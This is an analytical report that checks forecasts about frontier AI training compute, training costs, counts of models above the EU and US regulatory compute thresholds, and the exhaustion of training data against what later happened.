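Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary. Developers had been scaling up post-training compute quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon match pre-training compute, and it could not keep growing that fast for much more than a year. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. If the newspaper figure for Astra is roughly right, that prediction has come true. A forecast by You put the next pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP no earlier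 than 2027. The Astra figure is just short of that and may include some post-training.

### Can the largest run still grow 10,000-fold by 2030?

It is too early to judge the 10,000-fold projection, but the growth it now requires can be calculated. Ten thousand times GPT-4's compute is 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP. If the largest training run at the end of 2026 is Astra's, at about 10^27 FLOP, compute must grow 3.8-fold a year to reach that level by the end of 2030. Starting from Grok 4's compute, it must grow 4.5-fold a year. The executive summary can also be read as setting the deadline at the start of 2030, which would require almost sixfold growth a year from Astra's level.

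Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, using faster chips and running them for longer. *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, an investor's article by Heffernan that repeats Epoch AI's figures, reports that since 2018 the number of chips has grown each year by a factor of about 1.7, their speed by about 1.4 and the length of runs by about 1.5. Together, these increase compute about 3.6 times a year, or about 2.4 times without the longer runs.

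Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who starts a very long run is stuck with the methods and chips available at the start, while a competitor who waits can use better ones and may finish with a better model sooner. Epoch AI estimated that the longest sensible run is about nine months, and projected that frontier developers would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, the largest run can grow only if developers use more computing power at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power used at once in frontier runs has grown about 2.4 times a year, close to the 2.3 times a year for all of Nvidia's installed chips.

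Total capacity has recently grown somewhat faster than that. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, counts chips from all the major designers and finds growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. However, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new additions have grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so growth in the total will probably slow too. The required growth of 3.8 times a year is faster than either rate, so if run lengths stayed fixed, the largest run would need a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a frontier run used about 2.5% of them while it was running. If that was still true at the end of 2026, the share would have to reach 4 to 13% by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's feasibility study assumed that one company could obtain 10 to 40% of the supply, so chip supply alone does not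 rule out the projection.

The study's estimates of the physical limits were wide. The run that each would allow by 2030 is as follows.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
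| Delays in moving information through the model | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on developers. It based its estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, a lower-precision number format by two, and a longer run by three, or 24 in total. The run would therefore need about 200 times Meta's power, which Epoch AI gives as 6 gigawatts. The largest data centre Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 had about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI has found that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, which would make such a run plausible before 2030, at one very large site or across several.

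Communication between chips could be a tighter limit than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which summarises a paper by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, estimates that with present technology and a run of at most three months, training becomes inefficient above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is a thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4, but only a tenth of the projection. To train efficiently beyond that point, developers would need a nine-month run, faster links between chips, or both.

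A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeated that compute per frontier model could continue to grow at current rates until around 2030 without fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy production. It added that research and development already took up most of AI companies' spending on compute. The second point is more useful for planning because it suggests that the money for a 10,000-fold run may exist but be spent on something else.

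### The cost of a training run

Two cost projections are old enough to test in part. The British officials projected that a single run would cost $150 billion in 2030, assuming that spending would keep growing about threefold a year. At that rate, counting from GPT-4's release, a run in July 2025 would cost about $720 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest run that month, cost around $500 million. The projected cost was therefore 1.4 times the estimate, which counts as close.

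The projection has since become less accurate. The same growth rate gives a cost of $3.9 billion for the end of 2026. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1 billion, or some $700 million if hardware kept getting cheaper by a factor of 1.35 a year. This is a crude estimate based on an uncertain one, but even with a generous margin for error, the officials' path looks several times too high. The full projection runs to 2030, so it is too early for a final judgment.

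The British figure of $150 billion may also reflect the cost of a whole cluster rather than the cost of developing one model. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the cluster for the largest runs of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, while developing an individual model would cost billions. A developer uses a cluster for several years and for many models, so only a fraction of its price counts toward each run.

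The other projection came in 2024 from Ben Cottier, the Epoch AI researcher whose cost estimates the British officials had used, and his colleagues. They projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. The largest runs cost $500 million in mid-2025, so costs had to double in about a year and a half to reach a billion by the start of 2027. The rough range for Astra, $700 million to $1 billion, suggests that they nearly have. The projection is on course, but like the other one, it is too early to judge. Nobody outside the companies can confirm when a run passes a billion dollars, because developers rarely publish costs and the total depends on whether it includes failed runs, experiments and staff. OpenAI's total research compute had cost several billion dollars by 2024.

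## How many models crossed the legal compute thresholds?

The largest training run grew more slowly than Bengio's group projected, but regulators also have to plan for the number of large models, because the duties in the EU and US rules apply to every model above the threshold. Governments published almost nothing about that number. Two groups of outside researchers forecast it in April and May 2025. Their forecasts can be checked against public counts up to about the middle of that year, but later counts are too incomplete to test them well.

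### What officials expected the thresholds to cover

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the US threshold at 10^26 FLOP, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and more than any known training run had used. In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the AI Act, about half of GPT-4's estimated total. Kumar and Manning counted four models above the EU threshold at the end of 2023. Judging by Epoch AI's list of large models, these were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which came from three companies.

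The European threshold therefore covered existing models from the start. The European Commission said it was meant to "capture the most advanced models", meaning those at least as capable as the best so far. Under the Act, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example from making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. Providers can contest that classification when they notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission can also add models below the threshold based on criteria such as the number of users. The legal category could therefore include fewer or more models than those above 10^25 FLOP.

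In December 2024 the European Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" developed such models, and it kept the phrase in an edition from about March 2025. Epoch AI counted 24 models at the end of 2024 and 30 by mid-April 2025. The number of companies was closer to a handful, as the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from 12 developers. Four of these (Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Nvidia) had no model with an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP or more, so a fairly small error could take them off the list. The other eight were Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, and the Act covers only those that offer their models in the EU. The Commission never said how many companies it meant by "a handful", so this report does not judge whether the phrase was accurate.

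In the passage on small businesses in its proposed reporting rule, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to report (Federal Register, 2024). The rule's paperwork estimate doesn't include a number of companies, only a total of 5,000 hours a year for everyone who would newly have to report. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or about 80 hours per quarterly report.

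The range was wide partly because a company had to report if it crossed either the model threshold or the cluster threshold, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision to reach. It also had to report its plans for the next six months, so it could come under the rule well before it finished a model. BIS probably knew more than it published, because in January 2024 it had sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, and it treats the answers as confidential.

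Grok-3 crossed 10^26 FLOP five months after BIS proposed the rule, and Anthropic and OpenAI may each have had such a model by the summer of 2025. Three companies would be within the range, but the range was wide enough to include almost any plausible number.

### What became of the rules

The American thresholds did not last long enough for officials to collect the regular reports they needed to count the models above them. BIS had proposed its reporting rule to carry out the executive order that President Trump later revoked, and it told its staff not to enforce the Diffusion Framework, whose "controlled models" were also those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

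As far as the public record shows, the EU threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission (2025) repeated the figure in guidelines issued in July 2025, shortly before the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. According to a footnote in the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, an undated web page that seems to be from about the same time, the threshold is "currently under review". The page was still online in May 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a result. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its duties for high-risk AI systems. They kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, including the duties for models with systemic risk, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

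### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Iyngkarran Kumar, of the University of Edinburgh, and Sam Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, projected how much computing AI companies would do in total, allocated part of it to training, and calculated how many models of each size that part would be enough to train.

Kumar and Manning combined two growth rates for total training compute. In Epoch AI's database, the compute used to train all notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. Another analyst, Dean, forecast growth of 3.4-fold a year. He expected the number of AI chips to grow 1.35-fold a year, their efficiency 1.65-fold, and the share of this capacity that AI companies used 1.5-fold. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's rate three times the weight of the historical one, which yields about 4.1-fold a year. They called the weighting subjective and added random variation around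 the result.

They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to serving users, running experiments and other work. Dean projected that the training share would fall to 20% by the end of 2027, a decline they thought was too fast. Published estimates of the share vary a lot, and the figure for 2024 was 90% in one Epoch AI model.

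The projection divided training compute among models using a pattern that had held every year since 2017. Models ten times as large as others received, as a group, about ten times as much compute. In 2023, models with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, used about 90% of the year's total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, and models with between a hundredth and a tenth used almost 9%.

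Kumar and Manning also had to estimate the size of the largest model in each future year, which they expressed as a share of that year's training compute. GPT-3 used 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva used 15% in 2022. For 2025 onwards, they drew the share at random, mostly between 5% and 50%, with a middle value of about 16%. They favoured low shares because they expected more companies to train models near the maximum size. Their program then generated random models in each size band until they had used up the band's compute, and counted the models above each threshold.

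The largest model's share strongly affects the count of models near the top. A low share raises that count because it means many developers can afford a model of about the same size. Kumar and Manning said they had only a handful of past years from which to judge the share's range.

### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI started its forecast with the largest model and worked down. It projected how much a developer would spend on hardware for the largest training run, how much computing speed each dollar would buy, and how long the run would last. In the median scenario, investment grows about threefold a year and reaches $200 billion in 2030, speed per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, and the length of the run grows 13% a year. Together, these increase training compute 4.4-fold a year, close to the 4.6-fold trend that Epoch AI wanted to continue.

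Epoch AI then projected the number of notable models that developers would publish each year. In the median scenario, this number grows 18% a year, to 162 in 2030. To assign training compute to these models, Epoch AI used the distribution of compute from 2010 to 2024, when a few models each year came close to the largest and most were much smaller. It adjusted that distribution to set how many models would have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. In the median scenario, this number grows 11% a year, to 11 in 2030. Epoch AI then sampled the projected number of models from the distribution and counted how many were above each threshold.

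The other scenarios change three of these inputs. In the conservative one, investment stalls at $30 billion and only three models a year come near the largest. In the aggressive one, investment reaches $1 trillion and 56 do. Epoch AI found that the first versions of its scenarios would need more electricity than the world could supply for them, so it cut 2030 investment by about a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one. The figures above include these cuts. The aggressive scenario still needs about 700 gigawatts for training alone, roughly as much as the highest outside forecast for all AI computing. Epoch AI called that plausible but unlikely.

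Changing the assumed spread of compute across models can alter the counts by up to a factor of two. In the first few years, the forecast for 10^26 FLOP depends most on how many models use nearly as much compute as the largest, because only those can cross the threshold. By 2030 this hardly matters, since 10^26 FLOP would be average for a notable model.

Kumar and Manning calculate the number of models from a compute budget, while Epoch AI extrapolates directly from past model counts. But both took their past data from Epoch AI's database, and Kumar and Manning thanked three Epoch AI researchers for comments, so agreement between their results would be only modest evidence that they are right.

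### The forecasts beside the counts

The table gives the forecasts for models released by the end of each year. Epoch AI forecast 10 models "by 2026" and about 30 by the start of 2027, so its dates most likely refer to the start of each year. The table therefore lists its forecasts under the end of the previous year. Named models are those with a public estimate of some kind.

| Threshold | End of | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median (scenarios) | Public count |
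|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | None given | 24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | None given | 33 by mid-2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | None given | None |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | None given | Not yet due |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | About 10 | 3 or 4 named models |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 (10 to 80) | At most 7 named models |
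| 10^26 FLOP | 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | About 80 | Not yet due |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | None given | Not yet due |

The match for the end of 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kumar and Manning published in April 2025 and set the compute of 2024's largest model to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. Their program still had to produce the number of models below GPT-4o, so the match is some evidence for the method, but it is not a successful forecast.

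Mid-2025 is a fairer test, though only by a few months. The midpoint between the projected medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models, and Epoch AI's list had 33. Any count from 23 to 51 would have counted as "close", so the verdict would hold even if the list were off by 10 models in either direction.

The forecast appears to have been close for mid-2025, but this conclusion is tentative because the count of 33 models is uncertain. Eight of the 33 have no compute estimate, and Epoch AI included them because it judged that they were probably above the threshold. Nine of the other 25 have estimates below 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch AI included it. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are listed as separate models, although Epoch AI thinks they probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the list counts the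 same base model more than once, which Epoch AI's forecast was designed to avoid. The count could also be too low. If all 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out were above the threshold, the total would be 55, and the forecast would have been too low.

Epoch AI's page was still online in November 2026, but its newest entries date from mid-2025, so there is no matching count for the end of 2025 or 2026. The count rose by nine in roughly the first half of 2025. At that pace, it would have reached about 60 by the end of 2026, making the forecast of 77 about 1.3 times too high, which is still close. The forecast would have run fast only if developers had released no more than 18 models over the threshold in 18 months. That seems unlikely given how much more hardware they had, but nobody has published the count, so the verdict for 2026 is "cannot be observed".

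The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP did worse. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above that level on Epoch AI's list, and Opus 4's is speculative. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, brings the count to three, and GPT-4.5 would bring it to four if the higher outside estimates of its compute are right. Both forecasts were therefore too high. Kumar and Manning's median of seven for the end of 2025 is about twice the number of known models, and Epoch AI's ten is about three times. The differences are small in absolute terms, at three or four models for Kumar and Manning and six or seven for Epoch AI. The result for Kumar and Manning could easily change, since a single undisclosed model on top of the four would make their forecast close.

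The most likely reason for the shortfall is the shift to post-training, which also limited the size of the largest run. Kumar and Manning had assumed that 40% of compute would go into training models for release. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used less than a quarter of its compute that way in 2025. If the whole industry moved from 40% to a quarter, the forecast would have overestimated every model's training compute by a factor of about 1.6, and correcting for this would put several models below the threshold.

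For the end of 2026, the named candidates are those four plus GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Mythos and the OpenAI model code-named Spud. The case for the last two rests on a forum calculation of what their developers' chips could have done. Kumar and Manning's forecast would be close only if at least 16 models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's only if at least 20 did. That many is plausible, because a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But developers of closed models published no compute figures in 2026, so these forecasts cannot be checked either.

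### The missing official count

The EU should have the best data on this, because providers have to notify the Commission of every model that crosses the threshold. The Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. As of November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published this list or said how many notifications it has received.

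The Commission's first enforcement steps did not reveal how many models had crossed the threshold either. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set concerned safety and security, and that the Commission did not publicly name the companies that received it. The AI Office sent another set, on copyright and transparency, to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. That figure covers providers of general-purpose models of any size, not just very large ones. The Commission starts the general-purpose category at 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

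The blog Tech Jacks Solutions reported a lower count, 12 notable models above 10^25 FLOP as of April 2026, and attributed it to Epoch AI's database. No Epoch AI page seems to give that figure, and it is hard to reconcile with the 33 models that Epoch AI had listed a year earlier. Those 33 models came from 12 developers, so the blog may have confused companies with models, but that is a guess.

An official list would still differ from Epoch AI's for legal reasons. The AI Act counts all the compute that goes into a model, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by shifting work from pre-training to post-training. The Commission has written that the stages of a model's development do not produce separate models, which agrees with Epoch AI's practice of counting base models. Companies that modify somebody else's model could add to the total. However, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports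 that when the Commission issued its guidelines in 2025, the AI Office knew of no modification in use that was large enough to bring its maker under the systemic-risk rules. Post-training has become much more compute-intensive since then.

All the released models on Epoch AI's list came out before the duties began in August 2025, and the Act has special rules for these earlier models. An EU list of newly notified models might therefore share few names with Epoch AI's list.

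### Why a fixed threshold covers more models each year

In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 22 new models cross 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The yearly number rises because the largest training run moves further above the threshold, so more of the smaller models also exceed it.

A simplified version of Kumar and Manning's calculation gives nearly the same numbers. Suppose models are sorted into bands by training compute, each covering a factor of ten. Models in the second band are about a tenth the size of those in the top band, and as a group they get about a tenth of the compute, so the two bands contain about the same number of models. The forecast has about 15 new models in each band every year. When the largest run is ten times the threshold, one band lies above the threshold and 15 new models cross it in a year. When the largest run is a hundred times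 the threshold, as it would have been in 2026 if GPT-6 Astra used about 10^27 FLOP, two bands lie above it and 30 models cross. Growth of 4.1-fold a year moves the largest run up by about 0.6 of a band, so the number of new models crossing should rise by about nine each year. In the forecast it rises by eight to ten.

Under this arithmetic, each year adds more models than the year before, but the total does not grow exponentially. The forecast total almost doubles in 2025 but grows by only 40% in 2028. Even if the largest run stayed at 10^27 FLOP, about 30 new models would cross 10^25 FLOP every year, so a regulator with a fixed threshold would still have a growing number of models to oversee.

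Epoch AI also expects developers to publish 18% more notable models each year, which adds to the growth in its forecast. This part of the forecast is less certain because Epoch AI could not rule out that some of the recent fall in its own count is real.

### Thresholds tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning studied an alternative, a threshold that moves with the largest training run. A regulator could, for example, look up the largest model at the start of each quarter and apply the rules to every new model with at least a tenth of its compute. They forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of six to 35. A threshold of about a third of the largest run would cover six to eight models a year, and a threshold of about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24.

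The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest stays level because doubling the industry's training compute doubles both the compute available and the size of the models. In the middle case, the largest run uses about 16% of the year's training compute, and all models within a factor of ten of it together use 90%. That is enough for between five and six models of the largest size. If sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average model in this group is 39% as large as the largest, so there is room for 14 or 15.

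The stable forecast therefore follows from the assumption that the largest run's share will stay in the same range. Both the share and the count have varied in the past. The database has seven models within a factor of ten of the largest for 2020, 19 for 2021, 16 for 2022 and 11 for 2023. Epoch AI, which looked at data back to 2010, found a weak upward trend in a similar measure and a median of three models a year. A moving threshold would probably give a regulator a steadier workload than a fixed one, but not as steady as the forecast suggests.

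A moving threshold also lets one company's decision change the rules for everyone else. When xAI released Grok-3, trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25. By Epoch AI's estimates, only six of the 25 models with compute figures exceed that level, including Grok-3. Later versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been exempt, although they were among the most widely used models of the time. The reason would have been that a competitor had used much more compute to train a model that was not clearly better.

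Whether that would matter depends on the purpose of the rule. Kumar and Manning ask whether a model's danger comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the leading models. European law is closer to the relative view. It defines systemic risk in relation to the most advanced models at the time, and the European Commission can raise the threshold, or add others, so that it keeps singling those models out. BIS took the absolute view, under which a model does not become safer when a rival trains a larger one. In the Federal Register, it defined the models of concern by dangerous abilities, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological weapons or enabling powerful cyberattacks.

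Better training methods make it harder to justify raising the threshold on the absolute view. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. After three years, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like an older one trained with about six to 150 times as much. On those figures, a model that barely crossed the European threshold in late 2026 would be considerably more capable than GPT-4 was when negotiators agreed on the threshold. Raising it to keep the count near a dozen would exempt models like that one.

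Kumar and Manning suggested that governments could instead keep the larger number of models in scope, lighten the duties for the less risky ones, and hire more staff for supervision. A moving threshold would require the regulator to know the size of the largest run in the world. The Commission learns this only from providers that offer their models in the EU, and outsiders can't say with confidence whether the largest run of 2026 was twice the size of Grok 4's or larger.

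## Did training data run out on schedule?

Larger training runs usually need more text as well as more chips. Chipmakers can raise production every year, but people write new text slowly, and researchers have been trying since 2022 to estimate when AI developers will run out of it. British officials relied on a forecast that Epoch AI published in November 2022 and revised in June 2024. The revision moved the central date about four years later.

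### How the forecast works

Epoch AI's researchers forecast the year when a single training run would use the entire stock of usable text, which is all public text written by people except what is too low in quality to train on. They compared the size of this stock with the size of the largest models' training datasets, which grow much faster.

The revised *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Meta had recently said that it trained the largest version of Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion tokens, according to PBS. PBS also reported Epoch AI's estimate that datasets were growing about 2.5-fold a year. The stock was therefore 20 times as large as Meta's dataset, and a dataset of that size would grow to match it in ln(20) / ln(annual growth factor) years. That is 3.3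 years, or late 2027, at 2.5-fold growth and 4.3 years, or late 2028, at twofold growth.

The twofold rate follows from scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. For any amount of compute, there is a best split between a larger model and more text. With that split, the dataset grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fourfold a year, the dataset doubles each year. Villalobos and colleagues combined such a projection with one that extended the past growth of datasets. They gave 2028 as the central date for full use of the stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

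The table repeats the simple calculation for the low and high ends of their estimate of the stock.

| Stock (tokens) | Years from mid-2024 at 2.5-fold growth | Years from mid-2024 at twofold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 300 trillion | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 trillion | 4.6 | 6.1 |

Demand for training data grows so fast that a tenfold difference in the stock moves the date it runs out by only two and a half to three and a half years. Doubling the stock delays that date by nine months at the faster growth rate and by a year at the slower one.

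The date also depends on how much text developers use per parameter. For a given amount of training compute, performance is best at about 20 tokens per parameter. Meta used more than 200 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. This practice, called overtraining, uses more data and gives up some performance, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers might find it profitable to overtrain by a factor of up to 100. At that level, the text would be fully used by 2025, and at a factor of five, by 2027.

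### The wording of the 2022 version

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gave inconsistent dates for when good text would run out. The abstract said "soon; likely before 2026", though people often remember the forecast as 2026. The key findings gave a range of 2023 to 2027. The paper's two models had medians of early and mid-2024, and neither had a 90% interval that went past 2025. Looking back in 2024, Epoch AI described the old prediction as 2024.

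These dates applied only to high-quality text, which the researchers defined by what developers were then using. They estimated the number of words in digitized books (0.6 to 1.8 trillion), scientific papers (0.6 to 1 trillion) and public code (0.3 to 4.2 trillion). Sources like these made up 30 to 50% of the best datasets, and much of the rest was filtered web pages, so the researchers scaled up their estimates to a total of about 9 trillion words, or 12 trillion tokens. The largest dataset at the time already had 2 trillion words, and datasets were doubling in size about every 16 months.

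The stock of text of any quality was far larger, and the researchers expected it to run out much later, between 2030 and 2050. They estimated that stock at about 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. They thought that one rich company such as Google could probably get 100 trillion words, and all the big technology companies together 1,000 trillion. Getting 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record people's phone calls, text messages and video meetings.

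Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) were also much less alarmed than their headline suggested. *Will we run out of ML data?*, the post that accompanied their paper, called it an "unrealistic assumption" that trends would continue with no major gains in data efficiency. It put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%. That figure came from a poll of some of Epoch AI's staff, so it is weak evidence of the real odds, but it does show that the people who forecast exhaustion before 2026 did not expect it to stop progress.

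### What changed in the revision

Villalobos and colleagues attributed the later date to two findings from 2023. One was that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and papers, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold from about 10 trillion tokens. The other was that a model can train on the same text several times without learning much less from it, which raised the effective stock by a further two to five times. Together, these increases give 100 to 250 trillion tokens, somewhat less than the new central estimate, so smaller changes probably account for the rest.

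In total the stock grew about thirtyfold. With demand growing 2.5-fold a year, that is enough for 3.7 more years, close to the gap between 2024 and 2028. The main cause was that people found automatic ways to extract good text from poor sources, a possibility the 2022 paper had listed among its limitations.

The researchers had also underestimated demand, though by less. If datasets had continued to double every 16 months from 2 trillion words in October 2022, the largest would have had just under 5 trillion by mid-2024. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, more than the 9 trillion that the original forecast estimated for the entire stock of high-quality text. By its own numbers, the forecast came true on time in 2024. But developers did not run out of data, because they were no longer limited to the kinds of text that the researchers had counted.

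The 2022 projection was therefore too early. This is firmly established for the median dates in 2024, when the largest dataset with a published size was less than a sixth of even the lowest estimate of the new stock. The conclusion is tentative for "before 2026" because, although Epoch AI still described full use as in the future in September 2025, developers of closed models rarely say how much text they use.

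### Which version officials used

The British discussion paper of October 2023 could only have used the 2022 version. It gives the same growth rate for training data as Epoch AI's paper, over 50% a year. The UK government also wrote that to keep up the pace past 2030, developers would probably need to find high-quality data "beyond what is readily available on the internet".

The 2030 date is odd, since the paper the officials cited projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The officials didn't explain their choice. They may have used the start of the paper's range for when text of any quality would run out, or they may have chosen 2030 because the cost of compute also became a problem around then. They did not repeat the paper's earlier date, which turned out to be wrong.

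On 25 October 2023 the UK government also published *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), a paper by its Government Office for Science that it labelled as not a statement of policy. The officials wrote that at least one of four developments would probably have to happen for the current approach to AI to falter. One was that the leading laboratories would run out of high-quality training data. The others were a shortage of compute, a plateau in the scaling laws and slow adoption. They gave no date for any of the four.

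The International AI Safety Report addressed the question twice before 2026, first in its interim edition, which came out a month before Epoch AI revised its forecast. The table shows each official text next to the version of the forecast that its writers could have used.

| Date | Official text | Statement about data | Latest version at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | UK discussion paper | Growth past 2030 would probably need data beyond what is readily available online | 2022 |
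| October 2023 | UK Annex A | A shortage of high-quality data is one of four ways the current approach could falter | 2022 |
| May 2024 | Interim expert report | Developers could run out of training data, as a law firm summarised it | 2022 |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | Data is one of several possible bottlenecks | 2024 |

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in what appears to be a summary of the interim edition, wrote that models had already trained on "a third or more of the Internet". Taken literally, this is far too high. Epoch AI's August 2024 study of the limits to scaling put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words, or roughly 670 trillion tokens, and Llama 3's dataset was about 2% of that. The claim is closer to the truth for high-quality text alone. Epoch AI's revised estimate of that stock was about 50 trillion tokens before any allowance for repetition, and Llama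 3 used 30% of it.

The January 2025 edition drew on that August 2024 study, which had the newer estimates. No official text appears to have used the 2022 date for the end of high-quality text after Epoch AI withdrew it. The only outdated number still in circulation is minor. The British discussion paper, on a web page that the government last updated in April 2025, still gives data growth as "over 50%" a year, which is literally true, but Epoch AI's estimate by then was 150% or more.

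Outside government, the old date was still being cited shortly before the revision. In April 2024, *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported that a Stanford study had drawn headlines with a prediction that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of the year. The study's leader told Quach that he didn't expect companies to feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

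### Using up the text and running out of progress

The forecast that models will soon have used all the public text is easily read as a forecast that AI will soon stop improving. When the revised forecast came out, Fortune (2024) reported that AI systems "could soon run out of what keeps making them smarter". The British Annex A can be read the same way because it treats a shortage of data as enough to make the current approach falter. The discussion paper from the same month argues that a limit on any one input would probably not stop progress as a whole. Both documents can be right if developers respond to a shortage by changing their approach.

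In 2024, Epoch AI expected developers to fully use the stock of training text around 2028. In its May 2025 study of compute thresholds, it wrote that the stock "appears unlikely to limit AI scaling through 2030", and that power and chip manufacturing were more likely to. The two statements are compatible because a developer who has used every usable token can still train a larger model on the same text.

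A developer with a fixed amount of text can still improve a model by adding parameters, which researchers call undertraining. Adding parameters reduces one part of the model's error, but another part shrinks only with more text, so the gains level off once that second part is nearly all that remains. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this happens at the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in ordinary scaling. Unlike overtraining, undertraining produces larger models that cost more to run.

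Epoch AI calculated that 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP if compute is split optimally between model size and data. The rules of thumb of six operations per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter give a similar answer, about 3 × 10^28, because compute is then 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens. The run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 is only four times larger than the first figure. Undertraining, or using fewer tokens than is optimal for the model's size, could cover that gap, although the developer would get somewhat less for its money than with more text.

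Slower growth in compute also makes the text last longer. Villalobos and colleagues expected a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028. If GPT-6 Astra used about 10^27 FLOP in 2026, as the newspaper estimated, and compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run won't reach that size until early 2029.

Undertraining only postpones the problem, however, and Villalobos and colleagues thought that developers would need new techniques to sustain progress after 2030. They expected developers to find them because AI companies had been spending far less on data than on compute and would shift money to data once it became scarce. Others doubted that progress depended so heavily on scale. The researcher Nicolas Papernot told PBS that "we don't necessarily need to train larger and larger models".

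### What developers were using by 2026

The last developer-reported figure in this calculation is Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, from 2024. The amount of text used to train a leading 2026 model therefore has to be estimated from its compute.

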